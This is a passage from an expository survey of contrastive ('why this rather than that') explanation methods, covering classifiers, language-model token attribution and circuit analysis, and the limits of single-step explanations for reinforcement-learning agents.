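Word overlap strongly favors entailment over neutral but barely favors it over contradiction. The model may be using shared words as a sign that the premise either entails or contradicts the hypothesis, but not as a sign of which. This would fit with the model labeling only 6% of full-overlap examples neutral. But it labels 64% of them entailment and 29% contradiction, so one might have expected overlap to favor entailment over contradiction by more than 0.006.

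The negation figures come from a different procedure because attempts to erase negation from *h* were inconclusive. Two of the researchers instead rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand to include a negation while trying to keep the meaning. For example, they changed "The street is crowded" to "The street is not empty". The figures show how far adding the negation moved the balance towards contradiction. Some rewrites are not exact paraphrases (a street that is not empty need not be crowded), so part of the shift may reflect a change in meaning.

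They also tested clues in the hypothesis that are enough to predict the answer on their own. On MultiNLI, the data set they used for the overlap test, erasing these clues barely affected entailment against either foil. On a similar data set, SNLI, δ was 0.505 against contradiction and 0.463 against neutral. The clues in SNLI separate entailment from both alternatives about equally well, so naming a foil adds little to the explanation.

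The biographies gave the largest effect. The model chose among 27 professions and was right 87.5% of the time. Erasing gender gave a δ of 0.804 for paralegal against attorney, and the next largest was 0.225 for professor against teacher. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. A share cannot exceed 1, so a drop of 0.804 leaves paralegal with less than a fifth of the pair's probability, which means the model would usually have preferred attorney without the gender information.

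Masking names and pronouns in the same biographies gave a δ of only 0.105 for this pair, but other words may still have revealed the person's gender. Erasure may also remove too much. Since most paralegals in the data are women, a direction that predicts gender may also help to predict whether someone is a paralegal, and erasing it would remove both kinds of information. In that case, 0.804 overstates how much the model relies on gender itself. In both results, gender matters most for paralegals when the alternative is attorney.

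### What the method can miss

The method handles one foil at a time. Someone who wants to know why the model chose paralegal rather than any other legal profession would need a separate comparison for each alternative. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that a later version could project onto a space that covers several foils, but they do not develop this idea.

Erasure only removes information that a linear classifier can find. It also acts on *h*, just before the final scores, so it can only show what the last layer used. If erasing a concept changes nothing, an earlier layer may still have used it. This may have happened in the negation experiments, where adding a negation to the text clearly affected the answers but the erasure results were inconclusive. Masking avoids this problem because the changed text goes through the whole network.

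Jacovi and colleagues call their method global. The direction *u* is global because it comes from the model's weights and is the same for every input, and most of their results summarise a whole data set. But each δ starts from one input and the model's output for it, so the explanation of any particular decision is local. They use these local explanations to study mistakes, with the model's wrong answer as the fact and the correct answer as the foil. In one example, the premise is about men playing football and the hypothesis is that some men in jerseys are in a bar watching a match. The model answered "neutral", and the researchers point to "bar" as a sensible reason for choosing neutral over entailment.

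### Why this word rather than that one

A language model's last layer has the same form as a classifier's, but its classes are tens of thousands of tokens, each a word or piece of a word. The layer gives every token a score *w*ᵢ·*h*, and the model picks the next token according to these scores.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that a foil is especially useful for explaining language models. They gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". A standard method attributes this prediction mostly to "from", the last word of the text. That explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". When they asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the important word was "dog", and when the foil was "walking", it was "stop", which makes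 a word for something unwelcome more likely.

They adapted three existing methods for scoring input words, and in each case replaced the score of the predicted token with the difference between its score and the foil's. The simplest is erasure, which here means blanking out one input word and running the model again. The contrastive version is

(drop in the predicted token's score) − (drop in the foil's score).

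Some invented numbers show why "from" disappears:

| Input | Score of "barking" | Score of "crying" | Drop for "barking" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 9 | 6 | | |
| Without "dog" | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Without "from" | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

"From" matters most to "barking" on its own and not at all to the choice between "barking" and "crying".

Erasure requires a new run of the model for each input word. The other two methods approximate it with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. If *x*ᵢ is the vector for input word *i*, the contrastive gradient is

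*g*ᵢ = ∇ₓᵢ (score of predicted token − score of foil).

The gradient norm sums the absolute values of the entries of *g*ᵢ, so it shows how strongly a word affects the choice but not in which direction. Gradient × input is the dot product *g*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ, which can be positive or negative. The difference in scores is *u*·*h*, as in the method of Jacovi and colleagues. Its gradient with respect to *h* is the contrastive direction *u*, so this calculation also starts there, then works backwards through every layer to the input words.

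To test the methods, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". They ranked the input words by importance and recorded the rank of the word that determines the correct choice. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if that word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

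| Method | GPT-2, no foil | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo, no foil | GPT-Neo, with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

A random ranking scores 0.58 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for GPT-Neo, so the methods without a foil are often no better than chance. Adding a foil improves every result on this measure, although most of the gains are modest. Across this and two other measures of agreement, it improves 17 of 18 results. For GPT-2, the improvement is larger when the decisive word is further from the gap, which makes sense if methods without a foil overstate the importance of the nearest word.

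When GPT-2 preferred the correct word, adding the foil improved all three methods on all three measures, but the results were mixed when it preferred the wrong word. The mixed results don't necessarily count against the explanations, because the test assumes that the model relied on the word that determines which choice is grammatical. A model that gets the grammar wrong may have relied on a different word, and a faithful explanation would then rank that word higher and do worse on the test.

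The foil also helped people a little. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. With gradient × input explanations, they were right 64.0% of the time without a foil and 65.6% with one. With erasure explanations, they were right 63.1% of the time without a foil and 64.6% with one.

Yin and Neubig also examined how much the explanation depends on the exact foil. For each of a set of common words, they computed explanations against 10,000 foils and grouped the foils with similar explanations. When the model predicted "he", the foils "she", "her", "hers" and "herself" fell into one group. For "man", one group was mostly inanimate things, such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". So a questioner may not need to choose the exact right foil, as long as it differs from the fact in the respect they care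 about.

### Score differences in later interpretability research

In 2025 and 2026, researchers studying the inner workings of language models routinely explained the difference between two tokens' scores, though most did not present this as contrastive explanation. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, give a technical reason for using the difference. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single score has no fixed meaning. The added number cancels out when one score is subtracted from another.

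The difference is also easy to divide among the parts of a network. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each component adds its output to a running total, and *h* is the final total. Suppose that *h* = (3, 1, 2) is the sum of (1, 2, 0) from one component and (2, −1, 2) from another. With *u* = (1, −1, 0), the first component contributes −1 to the difference and the second contributes 3, for a total of 2. Real models also rescale the running total before the last layer. Chen and colleagues treat the scaling factor as fixed, then trace each contribution back through earlier components to the input words.

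One of their tests uses sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Alice". They traced the repeated name's score minus the correct name's score. The second mention of the repeated name received 7.3% of the total positive credit, against 22.2% for the first mention. In similar sentences with no repeated name, a name in the same position received 23.9% of the credit for predicting itself. This fits earlier findings that the model uses the second mention to suppress the repeated name.

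Chen and colleagues warn that a contribution is not the same as a causal effect. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit whether or not a name was repeated, and the researchers could see this only by comparing matched sentences. Even after choosing a foil for the output, researchers therefore still need to compare different inputs.

Benchmarks use the score difference to judge explanations as well as to produce them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods for finding circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for its behaviour on a task. If *m* is the difference between two answers' scores, the faithfulness of a circuit is

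(*m* of circuit − *m* of empty circuit) / (*m* of full model − *m* of empty circuit).

If the gap is 4 in the full model, 3 when only the circuit works normally, and 0 when no part of the model does, the faithfulness is 0.75. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used measures from the same benchmark.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of *m* is perfect and that the choice partly defines the task. If the alternative to "Alice" is a random name instead of "Bob", the circuit only has to account for the model's preference for "Alice" over an unrelated name. Another weakness appeared in the earlier three-class example, where the projection kept the gap between fact and foil but ranked a third class first. A circuit could likewise have a perfect faithfulness of 1 and still produce an answer that is neither of the two being compared.

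The explanation can be very small when the two outputs are well chosen. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied why Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the gap between the two words' scores almost perfectly, and disabling them removed nearly all of it. Whatever makes a verb likely at that point presumably raises both scores, so the circuit does not have to include it.

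Other researchers obtain the direction differently or let the user choose the target. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) takes the difference between the model's internal vectors for two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", each processed by itself. It then looks for components whose activity changes along that direction when the prompt mentions Italy instead of France. By default, the software package *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces up to ten of the most likely next tokens, with no foil, but users can specify a direction instead.

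### Wrong tokens and right ones

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, apply the idea to mistakes on standard benchmarks. Their fact is the first token at which a model goes wrong, and their foil is a token that would have led it back to a correct answer. They pass the difference between the two tokens' scores back through the layers to find which input words supported the error.

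In one case, the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma in a travel itinerary where "and" would have been acceptable, even though the instructions forbade commas. The word "commas" in the instructions did not count against the comma, although it clearly did in a larger model, Qwen3-4B. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern across the four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming. Masking about two of the most influential words was typically enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

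The scores for input words revealed a likely cause for most of the mistakes Tan and colleagues analysed, except in mathematics. In one calculation, the model correctly wrote 1.4 but then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. No word in the question explains that choice, and the researchers suggest that explaining it would require following the arithmetic through individual neurons.

Tan and colleagues could analyse only a minority of the mistakes, because they required agreement on where the model first went wrong, a clear preference for the wrong token, and a replacement that led to a correct result. Between 17% and 41% of the failures on each benchmark met these conditions, or about 200 of 926 overall. Since the conditions exclude cases for several reasons, these figures do not measure how many mistakes lack a single decisive token. Tan and colleagues do say that errors that build up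 over several steps will need contrasts between whole phrases or steps.

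## What triggered an action and what the action was for

Contrasts over several steps are also necessary when an agent makes no mistakes. Someone who asks why a robot turned left rather than right may want to know what it detected at the junction, or what it gained by turning left. A single-step method can usually find what the robot detected. It generally can't find what the robot gained, and the argument for this has three premises:

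1. A single-step method queries only the map from a model's inputs to its outputs. For an agent, this map is the policy.
2. In a sequential task, the reason to prefer one action to another usually lies in the action's consequences, in the agent's goal or in earlier events.
3. The policy alone does not determine what these are.

If the premises are true, a method can correctly identify what triggered an action and still leave out the reason for it. A trigger here is a feature of the current state without which the agent would have acted differently. The reason is whatever made that action better than the foil. An agent can have reasons in this sense without having thoughts. Even if its policy is just a table of states and actions, something explains why training on rewards produced that table rather than another.

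### Two worlds with one policy

An invented example is enough to prove the third premise. A robot at a junction can reach its goal by a short route of 2 moves or a long route of 6. It loses 1 point per move and gains 20 for reaching the goal. The robot can see a marker that is either on or off. In world A, the marker is on when there is ice on the second move of the short route, and the ice creates a 20% chance of losing 50 points. World B has no ice, and the marker is on when there is a parcel worth 10 points at the end of the long route.

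With no discounting, the routes have these action values:

| World | Marker | Long route | Short route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 2 − 0.2 × 50 = 8 | long |
| B | on | 20 − 6 + 10 = 24 | 20 − 2 = 18 | long |
| A or B | off | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 2 = 18 | short |

In both worlds, the best policy is to take the long route if the marker is on and the short route if it is off. A method that queries only the policy gets the same outputs in both worlds, whatever inputs it tries, so it has to give the same explanation. A foil tree would need only one test, whether the marker is on. Its explanation for why the robot took the long route rather than the short one would be that the marker was on, and that the robot would take the short route if it were off. This is true in both worlds, but it omits what the long route is for, which is avoiding ice in world A and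 collecting a parcel in world B.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to act on the explanation. Gritting the ice in world A would make the long route a mistake whenever the marker is on, because the short route would be worth 18 and the long route 14. Gritting the short route in world B would achieve nothing. The robot would keep following the marker in either case, so watching it afterwards would not reveal the mistake.

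As with the car choosing its road, the immediate rewards do not reveal the reason: the first move costs 1 on both routes.

More detailed output, such as the probability of each action, would not tell the worlds apart when the marker is on. The long route is then worth exactly 6 more than the short one in both worlds, so a robot that chose each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value would take the long route 99.75% of the time in either world.

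Jacovi and colleagues' method, which looks at the last layer of a network, may not help either. Suppose the robot's network gives each action a score equal to its action value. Their measure δ depends only on the gap between the two scores, which is 6 with the marker on and −4 with it off, so δ is about 0.98 in both worlds. Their projection can also discard what the two scores have in common. With the marker on, both routes score 10 higher in world B than in world A, and this shared amount is the only difference between the worlds' scores.

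### How much a policy leaves open

The problem in this example is a general one, known from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. As *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy, so we can't tell from the behaviour which one the agent was trained on.

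*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves a strong version of this for agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any value function *V* (an assignment of an expected total reward to each state), exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal and the values in *V* correct.

The derivation is short. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the optimal policy is π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)), which gives

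*Q*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*) + *V*(*s*).

The action value is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state *s*′. Setting the two expressions equal gives

*r*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*) + *V*(*s*) − γE[*V*(*s*′)].

We can put any *V* into this formula and get rewards that fit the policy. If slipping on the ice loses the robot points but does not change its path, worlds A and B differ only in their rewards, and each corresponds to a different choice of *V*. With the marker on, *V* at the junction is about 14 in world A and about 24 in world B.

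Someone with the full table of action values could tell world A, where the marker lowers the value of the short route, from world B, where it raises the value of the long one. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that action values do not determine how the reward for an action is spread over its possible results. A 20% chance of losing 50 and a certain loss of 10 give the same action values, so the table would not show whether the short route has rare accidents or a toll.

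These results concern agents that act optimally given their rewards. Real agents often don't, so another possibility is that the action had no good reason and training failed to find a better action.

### Where the reasons lie

The second premise is less clear-cut than the third, because it depends on what people want to know. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) support it with a small gridworld example in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent must pick up a key of any colour, carry it to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. A user asks why the agent moved right. It might have done so because it had picked up the blue key earlier, because the blue lock is some distance away in that direction, or because it prefers a fast route over the ice to a safe one around it.

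Gajcin and Dusparic use the example to illustrate how explaining agents differs from explaining models that learn from labelled data. They list four differences:

- State independence: supervised learning treats its training examples as independent of one another, but an agent reaches a state only because of earlier states and actions.
- Sequential execution: the input and the model's parameters are enough to explain a classifier's output, whereas the causes of an action may lie in the past or the future.
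- Explanation components: an action may depend on goals, plans, unexpected events or preferences between objectives, as well as on state features.
- Training data: a classifier comes with a labelled data set, which some explanation methods rely on, and a reinforcement learning agent has no natural equivalent.

These objections to single-step methods are not equally strong. If the state records which key the agent is holding, the past affects the action only through the present state. A foil tree could then cite "holding the blue key" without using any history, although it couldn't explain why the agent had picked up that key rather than another. The lack of a data set is mostly a practical problem, since one can collect states by running the agent. Making up new states is riskier, because some of them could never occur. The preference for speed over safety is the hardest case, because it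 comes from the rewards and no feature of the state records it.

*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, AAAI 2026) similarly argues that scoring the input features of a policy network may reveal which ones influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. The paper is an overview with no experiments, so it supports the second premise by argument only.

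Researchers tend to start from classifiers and extend their methods to agents. Baier and colleagues reverse this order, since a single decision is a sequence of length one. A method that works for sequences in general should therefore work for classifiers, but a method for classifiers won't necessarily work for sequences. Their paper traces the usual approach partly to a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA that emphasised classifiers.

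They distinguish explanations of an agent's decisions, of the algorithm that produced them and of the environment in which it acts. In the two-worlds example, the explanation of the policy was complete, and the missing fact was about the environment, which includes the ice and the parcel. Planning research has long had ways to include such facts. For example, a causal link connects an action in a plan to a later action that depends on it, and so shows what the earlier action contributes.

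Chaduvula and colleagues found a related gap in explanations of agents built on language models. They studied runs on two benchmarks, one involving airline customer service. Feature scores showed which broad kinds of behaviour went with success, such as choosing the right tools or recovering from errors, but did not reliably show which requirement the agent had violated in a particular failed run. These scores summarised whole runs and did not explain single actions, so they bear only indirectly on the argument here.

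### Shapley values for behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Many researchers have nonetheless applied feature scores to reinforcement learning agents, often without making clear what the scores explain. The most careful analysis concerns Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result fairly among the players who produced it.

Suppose a parliament has 100 members and needs a majority to pass a vote. Parties A and B have 49 members each, and party C has 2. The parties join a coalition one at a time, and the party whose arrival creates the majority gets the credit for passing the vote. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so the second party to join always gets the credit. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their different sizes.

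In general, let *v*(*C*) be the result that a coalition *C* achieves. The Shapley value of player *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over *C* without *i* of [ |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*) ],

where *n* is the number of players. This is the average amount that *i* adds on joining, over all possible orders. It is the only division that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the full result, players who always add the same amount get equal credit, players who never add anything get none, and the credits for a weighted sum of games are the weighted sums of the credits.

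To explain a model, researchers treat the input features as the players. *v*(*C*) is then the model's output when only the features in *C* are known. For an agent, there are several outputs one could choose. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three of them:

- Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a given action. With some features unknown, they average this probability over the states the agent visits that match the known features.
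- An outcome is the expected total reward the agent actually receives from a state. With some features unknown, the agent acts on partial information in that state and normally everywhere else.
- A prediction is an estimate of that total reward. With some features unknown, they average the estimate over matching states, while the agent itself goes on seeing everything.

Their main example is a car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and shows a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, and reaching the goal adds 10. The car turns right and then left, so its total reward is 8 counted from the first junction and 9 counted from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have reached the goal by an equally short route, while a wrong turn at the second would have taken the car off the map.

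At the first junction, the probability of turning right is 1 if the car knows the arrow, the distance or both, and 0.5 if it knows neither. Whichever feature comes first gets the credit of 0.5, which gives each a Shapley value of 0.25. The same calculation for the other targets gives these values, which apply to the arrow and the distance alike:

| Target | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
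| Behaviour (the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The first sign affects where the car turns but not how well it does. It also lowers the predicted reward, because a car that sees this sign still has a long way to go. A reader would be wrong to take the 0.25 for behaviour to mean that the sign helped the car, or the −0.25 for prediction to mean that it did harm.

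*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) showed that applying Shapley values to a policy explains the agent's decisions but not its performance, and that applying them to a value function explains only the value function's predictions. In noughts and crosses, for instance, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted reward is zero in every position. Suppose the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Every square gets a prediction score of zero, including the two squares whose marks make the block necessary. The outcome scores correctly give most of the credit to those two squares.

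Explaining behaviour can similarly mislead people about performance. In one of Beechey and colleagues' gridworlds, knowing the horizontal position contributes more to the probability of the best action than knowing the vertical position does. But the two contribute equally to performance, because knowing the horizontal position also makes the worst action more likely.

We can apply the same definitions to the robot at the junction. Treat the marker as the only feature, consider only the junction, and suppose that the marker is on half the time. With one feature, the Shapley value is simply the result with the marker known minus the result with it unknown. When the marker is on, this gives:

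| Target | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (taking the long route) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Outcome | 14 − 11 = 3 | 24 − 21 = 3 |
| Prediction | 14 − 16 = −2 | 24 − 21 = 3 |

The behaviour scores have to be equal because the policies are. The equal outcome scores are more surprising, because calculating them requires the rewards as well as the policy. Seeing the marker is worth 3 to the robot whether it saves the robot from the ice or leads it to the parcel. Only the prediction scores differ, because seeing the marker lowers the predicted return in world A and raises it in world B. This difference is a clue to the reason for the action, but a fallen tree that lengthened the short route by 10 moves would produce the same −2 as the ice.

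A high behaviour score makes a feature a candidate for the trigger of an action, but one still has to test it. Suppose that the car follows only the arrows and ignores the distances. Under the definition above, the distance still gets half the credit for the first turn, because on this car's journeys a distance of 10 miles always comes with an arrow to the right. An alternative definition mixes feature values freely and gives the distance no credit, but it depends on what the car would do at signs it never meets. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first definition for this reason. They warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning.

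Averaging the scores for a run's steps does not explain the whole run either. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contribution to the probability of any given action averages zero over the states the agent visits. For example, the marker adds 0.5 to the probability of the long route when it is on and subtracts 0.5 when it is off. Outcome scores need not cancel out, though Beechey and colleagues leave open what the average of these scores would mean.

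Computing the scores exactly is also difficult, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the scores instead. Outcomes are the hardest to explain, because each pair of a state and a feature combination defines a slightly different policy, and the future rewards of each policy have to be estimated. A four-by-four game of Minesweeper has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which makes more than 11 billion pairs. Beechey and Şimşek use a single network to cover all of them. Classifiers don't have a comparable problem, because running a classifier gives its output immediately.

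### Treating a policy as a classifier

An action can be treated as a class label, so a sceptic could argue that the difference is overstated and that methods for classifiers should work on policies without changes. Gajcin and Dusparic concede that this is technically possible, since researchers have used LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, to explain an agent's action in a given state. Two systems show how much this approach can explain.

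Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, present PolicyExplainer, which takes its inspiration from LIME and resembles a foil tree. It fits a decision tree to the agent's states and actions. Since the designers have the full list of states, they let the tree fit it as closely as possible, and it agrees with the policy at least 99% of the time. A user can then ask three kinds of question:

- For "why this action?", the system gives the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to the state's leaf.
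- For "why not that action?", it finds the most similar state in which the agent does take the other action, and shows the conditions for both states side by side.
- For "when does the agent take this action?", it gives the conditions for the three leaves that cover the most states with that action.

The answer to "why not?" compares two states from the agent's own task, and the high fidelity leaves little doubt that the rules describe the policy. If people needed only a contrast between states, this system should provide it.

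In one test case, a warehouse robot has to deliver two boxes and has room for both, but it only ever carries one at a time. A user sees it pass a box and asks why it moved east instead of picking the box up. The rules show that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. The user can then predict what the robot will do from what triggers a pickup, but still doesn't know why making two trips would be better.

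Mishra and colleagues call the robot cautious. They list rewards of −1 for each step, 20 for picking up a box, 350 for dropping one off and 500 for finishing. If the robot gets the 350 once per visit to the drop-off point, making two trips earns an extra 350 and the habit is sensible. If it gets 350 for each box, the second trip only wastes steps and the habit is probably a failure of training. As in the two-worlds example, the description and the rules fit both readings, but this system was not built to illustrate the problem.

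PolicyExplainer shows the purpose of an action separately from the tree. In a taxi task, the tree explains a move south by the positions of the taxi and the passenger, while a separate label gives the current subgoal, which is to pick up the passenger. Other panels show the expected reward of each action and the path the agent will take from the chosen state. In a test with ten graduate students, all ten found the pictures of states and paths, together with the subgoals, particularly helpful for understanding and checking the explanations, so they relied on more than the map from states to actions.

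The second system works on images. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, introduce VisionMask, a neural network that learns to produce a separate saliency map for each action an agent could take in a video game or driving simulator. It trains on frames from the agent's own runs:

1. For each action, the network marks every pixel of the frame with a number from 0 to 1.
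2. It replaces the unmarked parts with background and runs the agent on the result.
3. Training favours maps that make the agent choose its original action if they belong to that action, and maps that steer it away from that action if they belong to another.
4. The network also tries the reverse, replacing the marked parts. Training then favours maps whose removal leaves the agent with no preference among its actions.
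5. A penalty on the marked area stops the network from marking everything.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with LIME and four other methods. The table gives the percentage of test frames in which the agent chose the same action when it saw only what the map had marked:

| Environment | LIME | Best other method | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 78.7 | 92.2 | 95.9 |
| Enduro | 88.1 | 90.3 | 98.7 |
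| Seaquest | 90.1 | 95.3 | 99.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 84.5 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| VizDoom | 72.1 | 84.2 | 87.8 |
| Highway driving | 77.8 | 97.6 | 98.1 |

These results are strong for the chosen action, but they don't test the map for the foil, so they provide less evidence about how well VisionMask explains "why not that?". The researchers also checked this more directly by editing some frames by hand. In one frame, Mario moves left and the map marks a Piranha Plant, a hazard in the game. When the plant is removed, the agent jumps right instead, so the plant clearly triggered moving left rather than jumping right.

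"Mario moves left to avoid the plant" sounds like a complete explanation because the reader, who knows that the plant is dangerous, supplies the purpose. The map would look the same if moving left earned a bonus whenever a plant was in view. In a survey of 63 people, over 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions, but the survey did not test their understanding. Zuo and colleagues plan to combine the maps with information about long-term goals and future rewards.

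Saliency maps can point to a purpose more strongly when the agent attends to something far from its immediate action. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a Breakout agent digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The maps showed that it attended to the top of the wall, where the ball would later bounce around and score many points. Here too, one has to know the game to see why the top of the wall matters. Knowing what triggers an agent's actions can also be useful without knowing its goals. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps revealed that an agent was playing badly because it did not attend to the ghosts.

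The sceptic is right in some cases. If the task ends with the action, or the discount factor is 0, there are no later consequences to explain, as with an ordinary classifier. The sceptic is also right, for practical purposes, if the agent has a single goal and the questioner knows both the goal and what each action would lead to. In Miller's account, an explanation can leave out what the questioner already knows, and someone who knows about the ice in world A can work out the reason from "the marker was on".

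Some agents also receive their goal as part of the state. The taxi's state includes the passenger's destination, so an explanation from a tree can include the destination when the choice between two actions depends on it. Such an explanation names the goal but doesn't show how the action serves it. That is enough on an open grid, but may not be if the best route first leads away from the destination.

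Knowing the goal is not enough. Anyone watching the warehouse robot can see that it has to deliver both boxes, but not what would happen if it picked up the second box while carrying the first. To find out, they would have to compare the consequences of the two actions.

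## Changed inputs that the sequence would never produce

Even when we only want to know what triggered an action, not what it was for, we have to change the input to find out, and an agent's states can't vary as freely as loan applications. In the gridworld with coloured keys, suppose the state records which key the agent is holding and which keys are still on the floor. If we change "holding the blue key" to "holding the red key" and nothing else, we may get a world with two red keys and no blue one. The policy will still give an action for this state, so a search may return it as an explanation, even though no run of the task could produce it.

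A classifier's inputs can also depend on each other. Gajcin and Dusparic mention advising an applicant to get a master's degree while keeping their age the same, although earning the degree takes time. But another person of that age may well have the degree, whereas the rules of an agent's task can make a changed state impossible.

### Contrasts over several steps

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, build these rules into the definition of a contrast. Take a run of *k* steps in which the agent met the states *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ and chose the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ. *N*(*x*) is the action that the agent's network chooses in state *x*, and *T*(*x*, *a*, *x*′) is true if the rules allow action *a* to lead from *x* to *x*′. A *k*-step contrastive example consists of a set of features *C*ᵢ for each step, some of which may be empty. Changing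 only these features must be able to produce a run that obeys the rules and contains at least one different action. In symbols, there must be states *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ such that

*T*(*x*ᵢ, *N*(*x*ᵢ), *x*ᵢ₊₁) for all *i* < *k*; *x*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ on every feature outside *C*ᵢ; and *N*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *a*ᵢ for some *i*.

Without the condition on *T*, this would amount to *k* separate questions about a classifier.

Any other action at any step satisfies the last condition, much as Dhurandhar and colleagues accept any other class. To ask about a specific foil *b* at step *t*, one would replace that condition with *N*(*x*ₜ) = *b*. It would probably also make sense to require *N*(*x*ᵢ) = *a*ᵢ at every earlier step, because the alternative run could otherwise diverge from the actual one long before step *t*.

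The toy system in the paper has three features, each 0 or 1, and two actions, A and B. The network chooses A whenever the third feature is 1. When the third feature is 0, it chooses A in the state (1, 1, 0) and B in the state (1, 0, 0). In the run we want to explain, the agent goes from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1) and chooses A both times.

Taken by itself, the second step has a simple contrast. If the third feature had been 0, the state would have been (1, 0, 0) and the agent would have chosen B. Whether this could have happened depends on the rules:

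| Rule | Could the second state have been (1, 0, 0)? | The single-step contrast is |
|---|---|---|
| Any state can follow any other | Yes, even after (1, 1, 1) | independent: it holds as it stands |
| The third feature never changes | Only if the third feature was 0 in the first state too | dependent: an earlier feature has to change with it |
| The third feature is always 1 after a move | No | spurious: it cannot occur |

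Bassan and colleagues mainly use the second rule. Under that rule, the agent would have had to start in (1, 1, 0), where it would still have chosen A, and go on to (1, 0, 0), where it would have chosen B. The difference between A and B at the second step therefore comes from the starting state. Similarly, the target in a real navigation task usually stays where it is, so "the robot would have turned left if the target had been on the left" describes a task that was different from the first step.

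Under the third rule, the agent could not have chosen B at the second step, whatever happened before. Miller's account requires that the model allow the foil, so the reply under that account would be that the foil, B, was infeasible. The spurious contrast is still true of the network as a function, and a developer may want to know it, but it doesn't explain why this run contained A rather than B.

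### Joining explanations of single steps

The paper's main aim is to find sufficient explanations. These are sets of features that, when held at their actual values, force the agent to take the same actions whatever values the other features have. A sufficient explanation must include at least one feature from every contrastive example. Otherwise, all the features in that example could change, and the agent could act differently.

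An obvious way to explain a run is to find a sufficient explanation for each step and join them. The result is sound, because each part guarantees the action at its own step whatever values the other features have. But it may include features it doesn't need, because the rules can force some of their values. In the toy system with the unchanging third feature, that feature is sufficient for A at each step, so the joined explanation lists it twice. Fixing it at one step is enough, because it then has the same value at the other.

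A sufficient explanation is minimal if removing any one of its features would make it insufficient. A minimal explanation need not be the smallest one, just as a hiker can be on top of a hill without being on the highest hill. Bassan and colleagues compare four ways of finding explanations, all of which use a verifier, a program that can prove whether a network could ever give a certain output:

- The single-query method links *k* copies of the network together and treats the whole run as one large classifier. The time for each check can grow exponentially with the size of the network.
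- The step-by-step method explains each step separately and joins the results.
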